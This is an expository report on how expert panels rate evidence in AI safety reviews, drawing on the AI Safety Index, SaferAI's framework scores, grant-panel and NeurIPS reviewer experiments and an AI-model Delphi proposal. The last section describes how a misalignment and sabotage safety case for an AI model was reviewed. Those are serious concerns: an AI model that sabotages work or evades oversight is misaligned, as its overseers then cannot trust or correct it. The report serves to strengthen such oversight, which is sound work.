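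Panels can keep most of the benefit by making a block conditional. The reviewer has to name the fault, explain why the conclusion depends on the claim, and say what evidence would settle the matter. The claim then can't be rated "supported" until the developer supplies that evidence or a specialist from outside the panel finds that the objection fails. The block only prevents the developer from citing the panel's support for a claim that a competent member thinks is flawed, and doesn't give the panel power over the release.

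Averaging is usually the wrong way to combine ratings across claims. If a conclusion needs three claims to be true, excellent ratings for two do not compensate for the failure of the third. When reviewers express their confidence as probabilities, they can calculate the chance that all the claims are true. For three claims that are each 90% likely, that chance is 73% if the claims are independent, and anywhere from 70% to 90% without that assumption. Ratings from 1 to 9 don't allow this calculation, so the panel should report the weakest claim on which the conclusion depends.

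### The AI Safety Index

Two large exercises have rated AI developers' safety practices. They judge companies and their policies rather than the methodology of a particular test, but both had to solve the same scoring problems.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the fourth edition of a ranking by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven volunteer experts in AI research and governance graded nine companies, using evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and information sharing. The evidence came from public material up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the companies answered.

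Reviewers graded only the domains in their field. They gave each company one letter grade per domain, using absolute standards, and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. The institute doesn't mention any discussion or second round of grading.

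| Company | Average | Overall grade | Lowest domain grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |

These five companies each got their lowest grade, or joint lowest, in "existential safety", which covers plans to control AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Averaging lets good grades in other domains make up for this, so Anthropic's B+ for information sharing offsets much of its D+ for existential safety. That is acceptable in a ranking meant to pressure companies through their reputations, but it would be a bad rule for approving a model, because publishing a system prompt doesn't make an uncontrollable system less dangerous.

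The letter grades are also sensitive to rounding and to small changes in reviewers' grades. The institute's scorecard apparently rounds averages down. Rounding to the nearest grade would lift Anthropic to a B- and xAI from an F to a D-. OpenAI's average is 0.02 below the boundary for a C+, and the scorecard shows a C, although the text of the report gives a C+. With seven reviewers in every domain, raising about three of the 42 grades by one step would have been enough to cross the boundary. Yet the scorecard marks OpenAI as having fallen since the previous winter.

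Readers can't tell whether such a difference means anything without knowing how much the reviewers disagreed. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, and its methods and results include no measure of agreement. Suppose seven grades for one company in one domain had a standard deviation of 0.6, about two steps on the scale. Their average would have a standard error of 0.6/√7, or about 0.23, and many adjacent letter grades would be indistinguishable. The gap of 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, in fifth and sixth place, is surely meaningless, though Anthropic's lead of more than two points over Mistral is surely meaningful.

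Confidentiality is a fair protection for academics who grade powerful companies, but the Future of Life Institute could publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain, and the number of reviewers who graded it, without naming anyone. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) acknowledged that flexible weighting might introduce inconsistencies. Three of the seven reviewers in 2026 were not on the panel in 2025, so a change in a company's grade between those years may partly reflect the change of reviewers.

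The reviewers' comments show why a "cannot judge" option matters. In the governance domain, some found "not much to evaluate" for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others gave weight to the lack of reported retaliation against whistleblowers. All three companies received an F. The institute admits that it has difficulty distinguishing poor transparency from poor practice, and readers can't tell from a single grade which of the two a reviewer meant.

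Some indicators reward transparency directly, including one for answering the institute's own survey. Mistral didn't answer it and came last. The company told AFP that the assessment framework does not suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases open-weight models, but a company can write a safety framework whatever kind of model it makes, so this does not explain Mistral's low grades for not having published one.

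### Scoring the developers' safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rates a narrower subject on a much more detailed scale. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit. They scored 12 companies' safety frameworks, the policies in which developers explain how they will manage catastrophic risks, against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

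Each criterion has a checklist, and each score has a written description. The seven possible scores are 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%, with smaller steps at the ends to distinguish a complete absence from a brief mention. The researchers published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so a company or a critic can dispute any one of them, which nobody can do with the Index's averages.

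The descriptions partly depend on evidence that scorers don't have. At 90%, for example, "implementation appears complete, robust, and mature", but the researchers read only the frameworks, which state companies' intentions, and deliberately excluded evidence of what companies do. Scorers therefore have to guess whether implementation is mature or ignore that part of the description. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they measure whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, and that the boundary between "partially" and "moderately" addressed is not always sharp.

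One researcher gave the initial scores for three of the four dimensions, and another scored the fourth. Two more then reviewed everything, and the team revised the scores "until disagreements were minimal". This probably removed many careless errors. But no two people scored the same criterion independently, so the final agreement can't show whether the scores are reliable. The study reports no agreement figure, and its procedure could not have produced a proper one.

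A blind second scoring of perhaps 80 of the 780 items would fix this at modest cost. The researchers should then correct for chance, because most scores are low and two scorers will often match by accident. Suppose that each gives a zero to 70% of the items and a 25 to the rest, at random. They will agree on 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of the items. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, removes this effect:

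kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two scorers agreed on 79% of the items, kappa would be only 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

An independent scorer would be especially useful for G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates that came third, because SaferAI helped write G42's framework. The study discloses this, but readers still can't know whether people outside SaferAI would have given the same score.

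Overall ratings depend on the weights as well as the scores. Stelling and colleagues weighted the four dimensions equally, which put Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. In 2026, the Index's panel rated Google DeepMind's framework (C) above Meta's (C-), although both companies had updated their frameworks by then. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute attributed the differences between its ratings and SaferAI's to its reviewers' weights. One reviewer had emphasised risk treatment (the safeguards a company promises) and governance.

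SaferAI's own figures show that this explanation is plausible.

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis | Risk treatment | Governance | All four | Last two only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% | 17.5% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% | 19.5% |

Counting only treatment and governance reverses the order without changing any scores. But the Index doesn't publish its reviewers' weights, and neither exercise measured agreement, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the weights and how much from the scorers. A review panel can avoid this uncertainty by fixing its weights before it reads the evidence and also publishing the result under at least one alternative set of weights.

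### Delphi for confidence in AI safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines how to assign a level of confidence to such a case. It uses Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases that Robin Bloomfield developed with the computer scientist John Rushby. Its example is an argument that a model cannot help with cyberattacks.

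They propose Delphi for the lowest claims in the argument, those that rest directly on evidence. In their version, language models carry out the entire procedure. This is meant to make the probabilities more reproducible and transparent, since anyone can rerun the models and read the reasons they produce. A developer could also update its estimates whenever the evidence changed, which would be slow and expensive with human panels.

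Reproducible estimates can still be wrong. Several copies of one model have the same training and are likely to make the same mistakes, like the reviewers from a single background in the earlier example. Using models from different developers would help somewhat, and would also avoid asking a model to judge the case for its own safety.

Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put numbers on confidence, although the attempt could improve the safety case. Their worked example demonstrates the procedure but cannot test its accuracy, because nobody knows the correct probabilities for its claims. In a fair test, a human panel and a panel of models would receive the same file and answer questions about claims that someone later settles by repeating a test or inspecting the data. The test should include some claims that turn out false, since a panel that approves everything would otherwise get a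 perfect score.

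## What discussion does to a panel's judgment

The Delphi method keeps experts apart, while the RAND/UCLA and IDEA methods let them talk before they rate again. Experts' ratings are usually closer together after a discussion. This may be because they learned something from one another or because the less confident experts gave way, and the panel's final scores look the same in both cases.

A better test is to give the same file to a second panel and compare the two panels' results. If discussion helps reviewers find the right rating, members' ratings should move closer together within each panel, and the panels' results should also move closer to each other. If members merely follow one another, ratings move closer together within each panel, but the panels' results stay as far apart as before or move further apart.

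### Grant panels that judged the same proposals

The main experiments on panel discussion come from research funding, not AI. For *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) recruited 42 scientists who had reviewed for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and formed them into four panels. The panels drew on the same 25 real proposals for cancer research. In each panel, three members read each of its proposals in advance and scored it from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then discussed the best-scoring half of its proposals, and the three readers of each one gave it a final score.

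In all four panels, the readers' scores moved closer together. In the first panel, for instance, the average gap between the highest and lowest score fell from 1.9 points to 0.7. But the panels did not move closer to each other. For the 12 proposals that at least two panels discussed, the average gap between the panels' mean scores grew from 0.7 to 1.3. All four panels discussed two of the proposals, which the researchers called Foster and Henry:

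| Readers' mean score | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foster, before discussion | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 0.6 |
| Foster, after | 4.0 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| Henry, before discussion | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Henry, after | 5.0 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

This is good evidence that discussion did not bring the panels closer to agreement, but weaker evidence that it moved them further apart, because the increase in the gap just misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.051). Pier and colleagues also report Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The readers' alpha between panels fell from 0.23 to 0.10, but the first figure covers all 25 proposals and the second covers only those the panels discussed. For the discussed proposals, alpha was already about zero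 before the meetings.

When the members of each panel influence one another's ratings, separate panels can end up disagreeing more. Averaging three reviewers' ratings divides the error variance by three only if their errors are independent. If two of them adopt the third's opinion, averaging no longer reduces the error, and the typical gap between panels grows by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. In the experiment it grew by a factor of about 1.8. Twelve proposals are too few to show what happened in the meetings, but panels that each followed one member would produce roughly this result.

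Pier and colleagues describe a similar comparison from 2012, in which Fogelholm and colleagues randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels that reviewed the same 65 applications to the Academy of Finland. Discussion did not make the ratings more reliable.

In 2018, Pier's group reported that 43 reviewers showed no agreement about 25 NIH proposals. The reviewers gave these ratings before any discussion, so the ratings don't show how meetings affect judgment. They may also exaggerate how much reviewers disagree. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, point out that all 25 proposals had eventually won funding. When every proposal is good, the real differences are small and the reviewers' errors account for most of the variation. In two datasets that included weak proposals, Erosheva and colleagues estimated reliability at above 0.6. The dispute continues, because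 a later experiment with 412 scientists found low agreement on 48 NIH proposals even though half had not been funded.

The same problem could affect a safety review. A developer is unlikely to publish claims that it knows to be weak, so a panel may show low reliability because the claims are about equally good. Adding a few known faulty claims from old reviews would show whether the panel can tell good claims from bad ones.

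High agreement between reviewers can also be misleading. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, an analysis of an EU fellowship programme, found that reviewers agreed closely both before and after their consensus meetings, and suggests that the high quality of the proposals may partly explain this. When nearly all the scores are near the top of the scale, they will be close together even if the reviewers would rank the proposals differently.

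Discussion often has little effect on the final decision. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves only 10–13% of proposals across the funding line. A bigger change occurred at a health funder described in *Peer review of health research funding proposals*, where only 13 of the 25 best-scoring proposals had been in the top 25 after the first phase. Patients and other stakeholders influenced the second phase, so the new reviewers may have mattered more than the discussion.

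None of these studies can show whether discussion made the decisions better, because nobody knows the correct score for a grant proposal. Seeing how the research turns out doesn't help much either, since peer review is at best a weak predictor of later performance, according to a review quoted in *Registered report protocol*. Whether it would "be better for the reviewers not to meet," as Pier asks in Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, depends on what happens in the meeting.

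### Evidence that only one member has

The best reason for a panel to meet is that its members know different things, but groups are bad at using this advantage. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Stasser and Titus argued that discussion favours facts everyone already knows. Psychologists study the problem with "hidden profiles", decisions in which the best choice becomes clear only when members combine what they know.

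Suppose four reviewers judge the claim that the virus questions cover the steps where amateurs fail. All four know the same three reasons to accept it, from the developer's report. Each also knows one reason to reject it that the others don't. The virologist, for example, has noticed that one question describes an obsolete procedure. Each reviewer sees three reasons in favour and one against, and gives the claim a 7. They agree before the meeting, but together they know three reasons in favour and four against, which might have led them to reject the claim if they had shared them.

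The discussion probably won't reveal this. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know, a fact known to all four will come up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), and a fact known to only one will come up 30% of the time. All four private objections will come up in the same discussion less than 1% of the time. Safety panels are especially prone to this problem because they deliberately recruit people with different expertise.

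Lu, Yuan and McLeod reviewed 65 hidden-profile studies in 2012 and found that groups made better decisions when they brought up more of their unshared information. But people tend to give more weight to facts that fit their first preference, and experiments suggest that almost half of groups would still choose wrongly if members shared every relevant fact.

That finding is a problem for any panel that collects individual ratings first, since a rating records a preference. The panel still needs those ratings to measure its reliability, but it can reduce the harm by having reviewers also write down what evidence would change their ratings.

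### Agreement without new evidence

People also move towards each other's answers when they learn nothing else. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) gave simple estimation tasks to 144 people, some of whom could see the other participants' estimates, or the average, before answering again. Those participants' estimates became more alike and they became more confident, but their average estimate did not become more accurate.

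An identity from statistics explains how this happens:

average squared error of the members = squared error of their mean + variance of their estimates

Suppose four reviewers estimate how many of 100 novices could complete a laboratory procedure with a model's help. They answer 10, 20, 30 and 60, and the true number is 40. Their mean is 30, so its squared error is 100. The members' average squared error is 450, which is the sum of that 100 and the estimates' variance of 350. If everyone then moves halfway towards the mean, the estimates become 20, 25, 30 and 45. The members' average squared error falls to 187.5, so they are closer to the truth on average, but the panel's mean is still 30.

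The panel has also lost useful information. If everyone moves halfway again, the estimates run from 25 to 37.5, a range that no longer includes the true number. Lorenz and colleagues call this the range reduction effect, and it is dangerous for a developer that treats the highest estimate as its worst case.

People do not all change their estimates by the same amount during discussion, so the mean estimate can become more or less accurate. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) models this process mathematically and finds that the result depends on the group's initial diversity and accuracy.

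Lorenz and colleagues did not test whether early or senior speakers have more influence, but one of the meetings that Pier and colleagues recorded shows how a chair might influence a panel. Three readers had each announced a final score of 4 for a proposal called Molloy. The chair remarked that the panel had raised "pretty serious concerns" and that 4 was a very high score. All three readers changed to 5. The readers in another panel had started with the same average score for Molloy, 3.0, and their average did not change. The chair may have been right about the concerns, and one case cannot show whether the argument or the chair's position changed the scores.

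### When discussion improves accuracy

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which discussion produced better answers. At an event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 people answered eight questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. They then formed groups of five and tried to agree on answers to four of the questions, with one minute for each. Everyone then answered all eight questions again alone.

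The researchers had complete data for 280 groups, with 1,400 members in total. The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 members' first answers. A second chance to think doesn't explain this, because the averages for questions nobody had discussed improved by less than 3%.

As in the NIH experiment, answers became more alike within groups and less alike between them. But Navajas and colleagues averaged several groups' answers, which cancels much of the difference between groups. A single group's agreed answer was no more accurate than the average of five independent answers.

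An invented example shows why the number of groups matters. Suppose people share an error of 5 units, and their individual errors have a variance of 100. Discussion reduces the shared error to 3, but each group's answer has a variance of 36, compared with 20 for the average of five independent people. The expected squared error is the square of the shared error plus the variance:

| | Independent answers, averaged | Groups' agreed answers, averaged |
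|---|---|---|
| One group of five | 25 + 20 = 45 | 9 + 36 = 45 |
| Four groups of five | 25 + 5 = 30 | 9 + 9 = 18 |

A safety review normally has one panel, so it may get little of this benefit. Its questions are also different. People can work out the height of the Eiffel Tower by comparing it with buildings they know, and someone who hears a good comparison can recognise it. Reviewers arguing about whether a gap in the evidence deserves a 4 or a 6 have no such check. They may also have a reputation or a contract at stake, which nobody in the Buenos Aires audience did. The Buenos Aires groups exchanged reasons, whereas Lorenz and colleagues' participants saw only numbers.

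A more recent experiment is closer to safety reviewing, though its participants were not experts. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people read a debate between two AI systems about an unfamiliar technology and chose which of two statements was true. Some then discussed the question for 3 to 10 minutes in groups of two to four, with a neutral coordinator. Their answers were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% of the time afterwards.

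Carro and colleagues rank voting without discussion first among the group methods because it improved most on what people believed before reading the debate, but the final results hardly differ. Simple majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, and votes weighted by confidence 65.3%. Discussion brought these participants little benefit but did no measurable harm.

Discussion harmed some panels of AI models, so the automated Delphi procedure described earlier could have the same problem. Carro and colleagues gave three copies of one model different beliefs about the topic and required them to agree. The copy in the minority changed its answer 54% of the time, compared with 5% for copies in the majority, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Accuracy rose from 58% to 64% in panels of seven that included several different models and did not have to agree.

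### How to run the meeting

These findings suggest the following procedure:

1. Before the meeting, each member privately rates every claim. For the claims on which the conclusion depends, the member also sends the coordinator any relevant evidence that the others may not have.
2. The coordinator circulates the ratings, reasons and evidence without names.
3. The panel begins with the claim on which the ratings differ most.
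4. Each member presents evidence that the others lack before anyone argues for a rating.
5. If everyone agrees on a claim that the conclusion depends on, the chair asks one member to argue against it.
6. The chair gives an opinion last, or not at all.
7. Everyone rates the claim again in private.
8. Members who change a rating record the old score, the new score and the reason.

The second private rating has the best support. In Navajas and colleagues' experiment, the average of the members' revised answers was more accurate overall than the average of the answers their groups had agreed on. The results from AI panels are also evidence against forcing members to agree.

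Researchers have also tested devil's advocates, who argue against the favoured option. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but had more personal conflict. Similar experiments suggest that the benefit may shrink when the crucial facts are harder to uncover. It makes sense to use a devil's advocate only for the few claims that could overturn the conclusion.

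The evidence for asking members what only they know is less direct. Groups decide better when members share more of this information, but a chair's request may not be enough to make them share it. Asking in writing before the meeting should help, because members then don't have to interrupt a discussion that favors a different conclusion.

Circulating anonymous ratings is an established part of Delphi and IDEA, but work by Lorenz and colleagues suggests that when people see only each other's numbers, their ratings can converge without becoming more accurate. The coordinator should therefore always send the reasons with the ratings.

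The remaining steps are reasonable precautions that the experiments described here did not test separately. Starting with the widest disagreement lets the panel spend its time on claims that members need to settle. But it would miss a hidden profile like the one in the virus example, because all four reviewers had given that claim the same rating. Members should therefore submit evidence even for claims they expect everyone to agree on.

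Having the chair speak last should prevent cases like Molloy, though the panel will sometimes hear a good argument late. Written reasons help an observer distinguish a reviewer who learned something from one who gave way, which is often hard to do from scores alone. In the NIH data analysed in *NIH peer review*, only 43% of the assigned reviewers who changed their overall score after discussion also changed their scores for the individual criteria. A useful record would give the reason for a change, as in "7 to 4, because the virologist showed that question 12 describes an obsolete procedure", rather than just "7 to 4, after discussion".

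If a developer can afford enough specialists, it should split them into two or three groups that follow this procedure separately, then average their revised ratings. Each group needs someone who understands each important part of the evidence, so nine reviewers with only one virologist should stay together. Separate groups come closer to the conditions in which discussion improved accuracy in Buenos Aires, and they let the developer measure agreement between panels.

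## Checking one assessment against another by cross-reading

When two groups rate the same file separately, a developer can see how much the result depends on who did the rating. Most reviews can afford only one panel, but someone outside the panel can still check its assessment against the evidence, the rating scale or assessments of other models. These are all forms of cross-reading, and they find different errors. The costs in the table are rough estimates.

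| Form | What it can find | What it will probably miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second reader compares a panel's scores with its comments | Scores that don't follow from the stated reasons; one fault counted twice | A clear comment that is factually wrong | Hours |
| One reader compares the assessments of several models | Different standards for similar evidence | A standard that is too lenient for every model | Days |
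| Two panels judge the same evidence without contact | Ratings that depend on the choice of panel; faults that only one panel noticed | Faults in the evidence that both panels read | About as much as the first panel |
| Another organisation examines the work and asks its own questions | Missing evidence; assumptions that insiders no longer notice | Facts that the developer hides from everyone | Weeks or months |

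Suppose a panel gives the virus questions an 8 for covering the steps where amateurs fail, but comments that two of those steps are covered only by questions that test memory. On the scale described earlier, that comment belongs with a rating of 4 to 6. A second reader can notice the mismatch without knowing any virology. The reader should return the claim to the panel instead of correcting the score, because the comment may be wrong instead.

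The European Commission makes contradictions between comments and scores easy to spot in grant reviews. It defines a "significant weakness" as one that pushes the score for a criterion below the passing threshold, normally 3 out of 5. A report that mentions a significant weakness but gives that criterion 3.5 must therefore contain a mistake. The Commission also tells experts to agree on their comments before their scores, so that they don't choose a score and then look for reasons to justify it.

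If two panels each find that a developer used only basic prompts, but one scores the claim 6 and the other scores it 3, each assessment is consistent on its own, and only someone who reads both will notice that the panels applied different standards. The Commission applies a similar check when applicants resubmit a proposal within two years under comparable conditions. The experts must justify any comments or scores that differ significantly from the previous ones.

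That rule would suit developers that reuse a safety argument for each new model. But reviewers should also have to justify an unchanged rating, because evidence that was good enough for a weak model may not be enough for a stronger one.

### Cross-readers in European research funding

European funders use several of these checks. In COST, a programme that supports research networks, remote experts first agree on a report and marks for each proposal. According to Belgium's science policy office (BELSPO, 2021), a review panel then validates the reports, resolves remaining differences between the experts and tries to make the marking consistent across proposals.

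Pathfinder Open, a European programme for early-stage technology, has let its cross-readers directly influence the score. Sepúlveda Escribano, a chemist at the University of Alicante, describes the procedure from an evaluator's point of view. Four experts independently score each proposal. The proposals with a realistic chance, about four times as many as the programme can fund, then go to four cross-readers. For each criterion, each cross-reader picks the expert comment they agree with most and adopts that expert's score. The result is the median of all eight scores.

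Suppose four experts score a proposal 3, 4, 4.5 and 5 for excellence, and the threshold is 4. Their median is 4.25, so the proposal passes. If all four cross-readers prefer the comment of the expert who gave a 3, they add four more 3s, the median of the eight scores falls to 3, and the proposal fails. If each cross-reader prefers a different comment, the median stays at 4.25. One critical expert with a convincing argument can therefore outweigh three colleagues, which rarely happens when a panel takes the median of its own ratings.

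The cross-readers can only adopt a score that an expert has already given, so they cannot lower the median for a fault that all four experts missed. They can bring up the fault when the panel meets, where they have to explain their choices. A safety review should let cross-readers add a fault in writing and send it back to the panel.

Baimpos and colleagues studied a similar procedure in FET-Open, where the second group of experts also supported one or another of the remote assessments. They conclude that this group contributed significantly to identifying and promoting the best proposals. Their data can show that the second group changed the ranking but not whether the new ranking was better, a limitation shared by the studies of panel discussion.

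KTH, a Swedish university, describes a version of Pathfinder Open in which applicants may reply to the experts' comments before a committee discusses the proposal and sets the final score. A developer could likewise correct factual errors in a draft assessment before the cross-reader sees it. The reply should be written and kept on file so that others can see whether the developer corrected a fact or argued for a better rating.

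Checking a report takes much less time than agreeing on it. EU-Rail (2024), a European partnership for rail research, planned two hours for each consensus discussion and some extra time for quality control, although some panels worked long hours. In an earlier call, an EU-Rail panel spent a full day on the first draft of one report, then two hours the next day going through the quality-control comments and finalising the text.

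### Two committees for the same paper

The clearest measurements of how often two panels disagree come from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Its organisers twice sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, analyse the experiment they ran in 2014. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report a larger one from 2021, in which neither committee knew that another had the same paper.

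The last row of the table gives Cohen's kappa, calculated from the counts above it.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Both rejected, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| The committees split | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |

In both years, each committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Overall agreement was higher, at around three quarters, mainly because both committees rejected most papers.

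The 2021 figure also slightly overstates agreement, because it counts as agreements 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without them, the committees disagreed on 27% of papers and kappa is 0.31. But authors tend to withdraw papers with bad reviews, and both committees would probably have rejected many of these.

On 24 papers in 2021, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous. The correlation between their average scores rose only from 0.575 to 0.586 between the initial and final reviews, so the discussion and the authors' replies did little to increase their agreement.

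Cortes and Lawrence also estimated where differences between individual reviewers come from. They divided each score into the quality that all reviewers see in a paper (variance 1.28), the reviewer's general tendency to score high or low (0.24), and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper (1.27). The general tendency accounts for only about 9% of the total variance. Someone who compares assessments for consistent standards can correct that part, but the much larger differences of opinion remain.

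After the correction for strictness, two individual reviewers' scores should have a correlation of 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27), or about 0.50. Cortes and Lawrence compare this with the correlation of 0.55 they found between the committees. But each committee's score was an average over at least three reviewers, and the Spearman–Brown formula predicts a correlation of about 0.75 between such averages. The committees therefore agreed less than the model implies. Perhaps the reviewers on each committee influenced one another, which would make their shared judgment of quality look more objective than it was.

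After the 2021 decisions, the organisers showed each committee's chairs the other committee's reviews and received feedback on 99 of the 203 split papers. In 48% of the responses, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In another 45%, the chair stood by their own committee, and in only 7% did the chair think the other committee was right. Sometimes one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof. Such disagreements are the most useful for a safety review, because someone can check which committee is right.

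The inconsistency of ethics reviews is worrying for safety panels, which also look for rare but serious problems. One set of committees flagged 23 papers for possible ethical concerns and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute this to reviewers' uncertainty about what to flag. A safety panel can reduce that uncertainty by describing in advance, with examples, what counts as a serious fault.

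The conference results do not predict the results of safety reviews. Judging whether a paper is novel enough depends more on taste than judging whether a file contains evidence for a claim. But conference reviewers work in a field with established standards, and AI safety evaluation has few. Cortes and Lawrence also warn against aiming for consistency alone, since two committees could agree perfectly by counting each paper's references.

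Assigning a second committee to a tenth of the papers increased the organisers' total workload by about 10%. A developer could similarly save money by giving a second panel only the claims on which its conclusion depends, plus a random sample of the others. It would have to choose these claims before the first panel reports, or the second panel could guess which ones the first panel had found problems with.

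### Twenty claims and two panels

Suppose two panels each decide whether the evidence supports 20 claims about a model, with these results:

| | Panel B passes | Panel B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A passes | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Panel A fails | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 14 | 6 | 20 |

The panels agree on 15 claims, so their raw agreement is 0.75. To find how much of this chance would produce, suppose that panel A passes 75% of claims at random and panel B passes 70%. They would both pass a claim 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5% of the time and both fail it 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.60, and

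kappa = (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375

The panels achieved a little over a third of the possible improvement on chance, which is close to the NeurIPS results. But this figure is very uncertain because it is based on only 20 claims, with a rough 95% confidence interval of −0.10 to 0.85.

Kappa also depends on the proportion of claims that are good. If both panels had passed 15 claims, failed none in common and split on the same five, raw agreement would still be 0.75, but kappa would be −0.14. The report should therefore give all four counts (both passed, both failed, only the first panel passed, only the second passed), since neither raw agreement nor kappa alone shows how the verdicts were distributed.

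The remaining work is on the five split claims. Averaging the panels' ratings would hide the disagreement, and asking a third panel to break the tie would only show which side more people take. It is better to find out why the panels differ:

1. The coordinator keeps both sets of original ratings and marks which of the five claims the developer's conclusion depends on.
2. The panels exchange written reasons for these claims.
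3. If one panel cites a fact that the other missed, someone with access to the data checks it, and both panels rate the claim again.
4. If the panels understood the claim differently, the coordinator rewrites it and both panels rate the new version.
5. If they agree on the facts but still disagree about their importance, the report lists the claim as disputed and gives both arguments.

For example, panel A may have passed two claims because it overlooked a note that the model refused many of the questions. The panels may have disagreed on two others because one took "novice" to mean a biology student and the other took it to mean someone with no training. The fifth may be a real disagreement about whether a written test can measure practical help. The first four can probably be settled, but the fifth needs a different test. Few NeurIPS chairs changed sides, which suggests that exchanging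 reasons will not be enough by itself.

Until then, the developer should not count any of the five as supported. NeurIPS used the opposite default in 2021, accepting papers its committees disagreed on unless somebody found a fatal flaw. It accepted 92 papers that would otherwise have been rejected, and turned down four that one committee had accepted because they had such a flaw. The rule was reasonable for a conference, where an extra mediocre paper does little harm.

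The report should publish the original kappa of 0.375 even if the panels end up agreeing on 19 claims, because only their first ratings were independent.

Two panels can also help estimate how many faults both missed. Suppose panel A finds 10 faults in the file and panel B finds 8, of which 4 are on both lists. Panel B found 4 of panel A's 10 faults, so it seems to find about 40% of what is there. If its 8 faults are 40% of the total, the total is 20. The panels found 14 different faults between them, so about six remain that neither found.

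Biologists use this calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes that the panels worked independently, that every fault on the lists is real and that all faults are equally easy to find. In practice, both panels will find the obvious faults, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If the estimate is that six faults remain, the developer should expect at least that many. The estimate excludes faults that no reader could detect from the file.

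### Anthropic's internal review and METR's

Anthropic had its own Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR review its 2025 sabotage report, as a trial of what it called "a potential future accountability process". In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a member of the team behind the report says that the internal reviewers had access to the same information as the authors, checked the facts and wrote a critique.

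The internal team and METR both agreed that the risk was very low. According to the talk, the internal team disputed some of the report's framing, and METR disputed some details. In its ratings, METR only "mostly" agreed with two of Anthropic's three main claims. Anthropic does not endorse every concern in the two reviews and thinks more discussion and time could have resolved some of the disagreements.

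This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate panels would be. METR began its official review on 20 August 2025 and received a draft of the internal review shortly afterwards, more than two months before it published its own. METR gives no ratings from before it read the draft, so readers cannot tell how much the internal team influenced it. If METR had first recorded a rating for each claim, readers could have compared the two reviews and seen which of METR's opinions changed.

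However, METR's questions exposed a mistaken answer from Anthropic about training pressure on the model's written reasoning, even though Anthropic's own team was reviewing the report around the same time. Outside reviewers may question assumptions that everyone inside a company takes for granted.

Reading the internal review early also helps, because insiders know where the weak points are and an external team with limited time can start there. METR could have had both benefits by dividing its staff. It first kept Anthropic's material within a small team, and Anthropic later let it share information with the rest of its core staff. Some of these colleagues could have rated the claims before reading the internal review.

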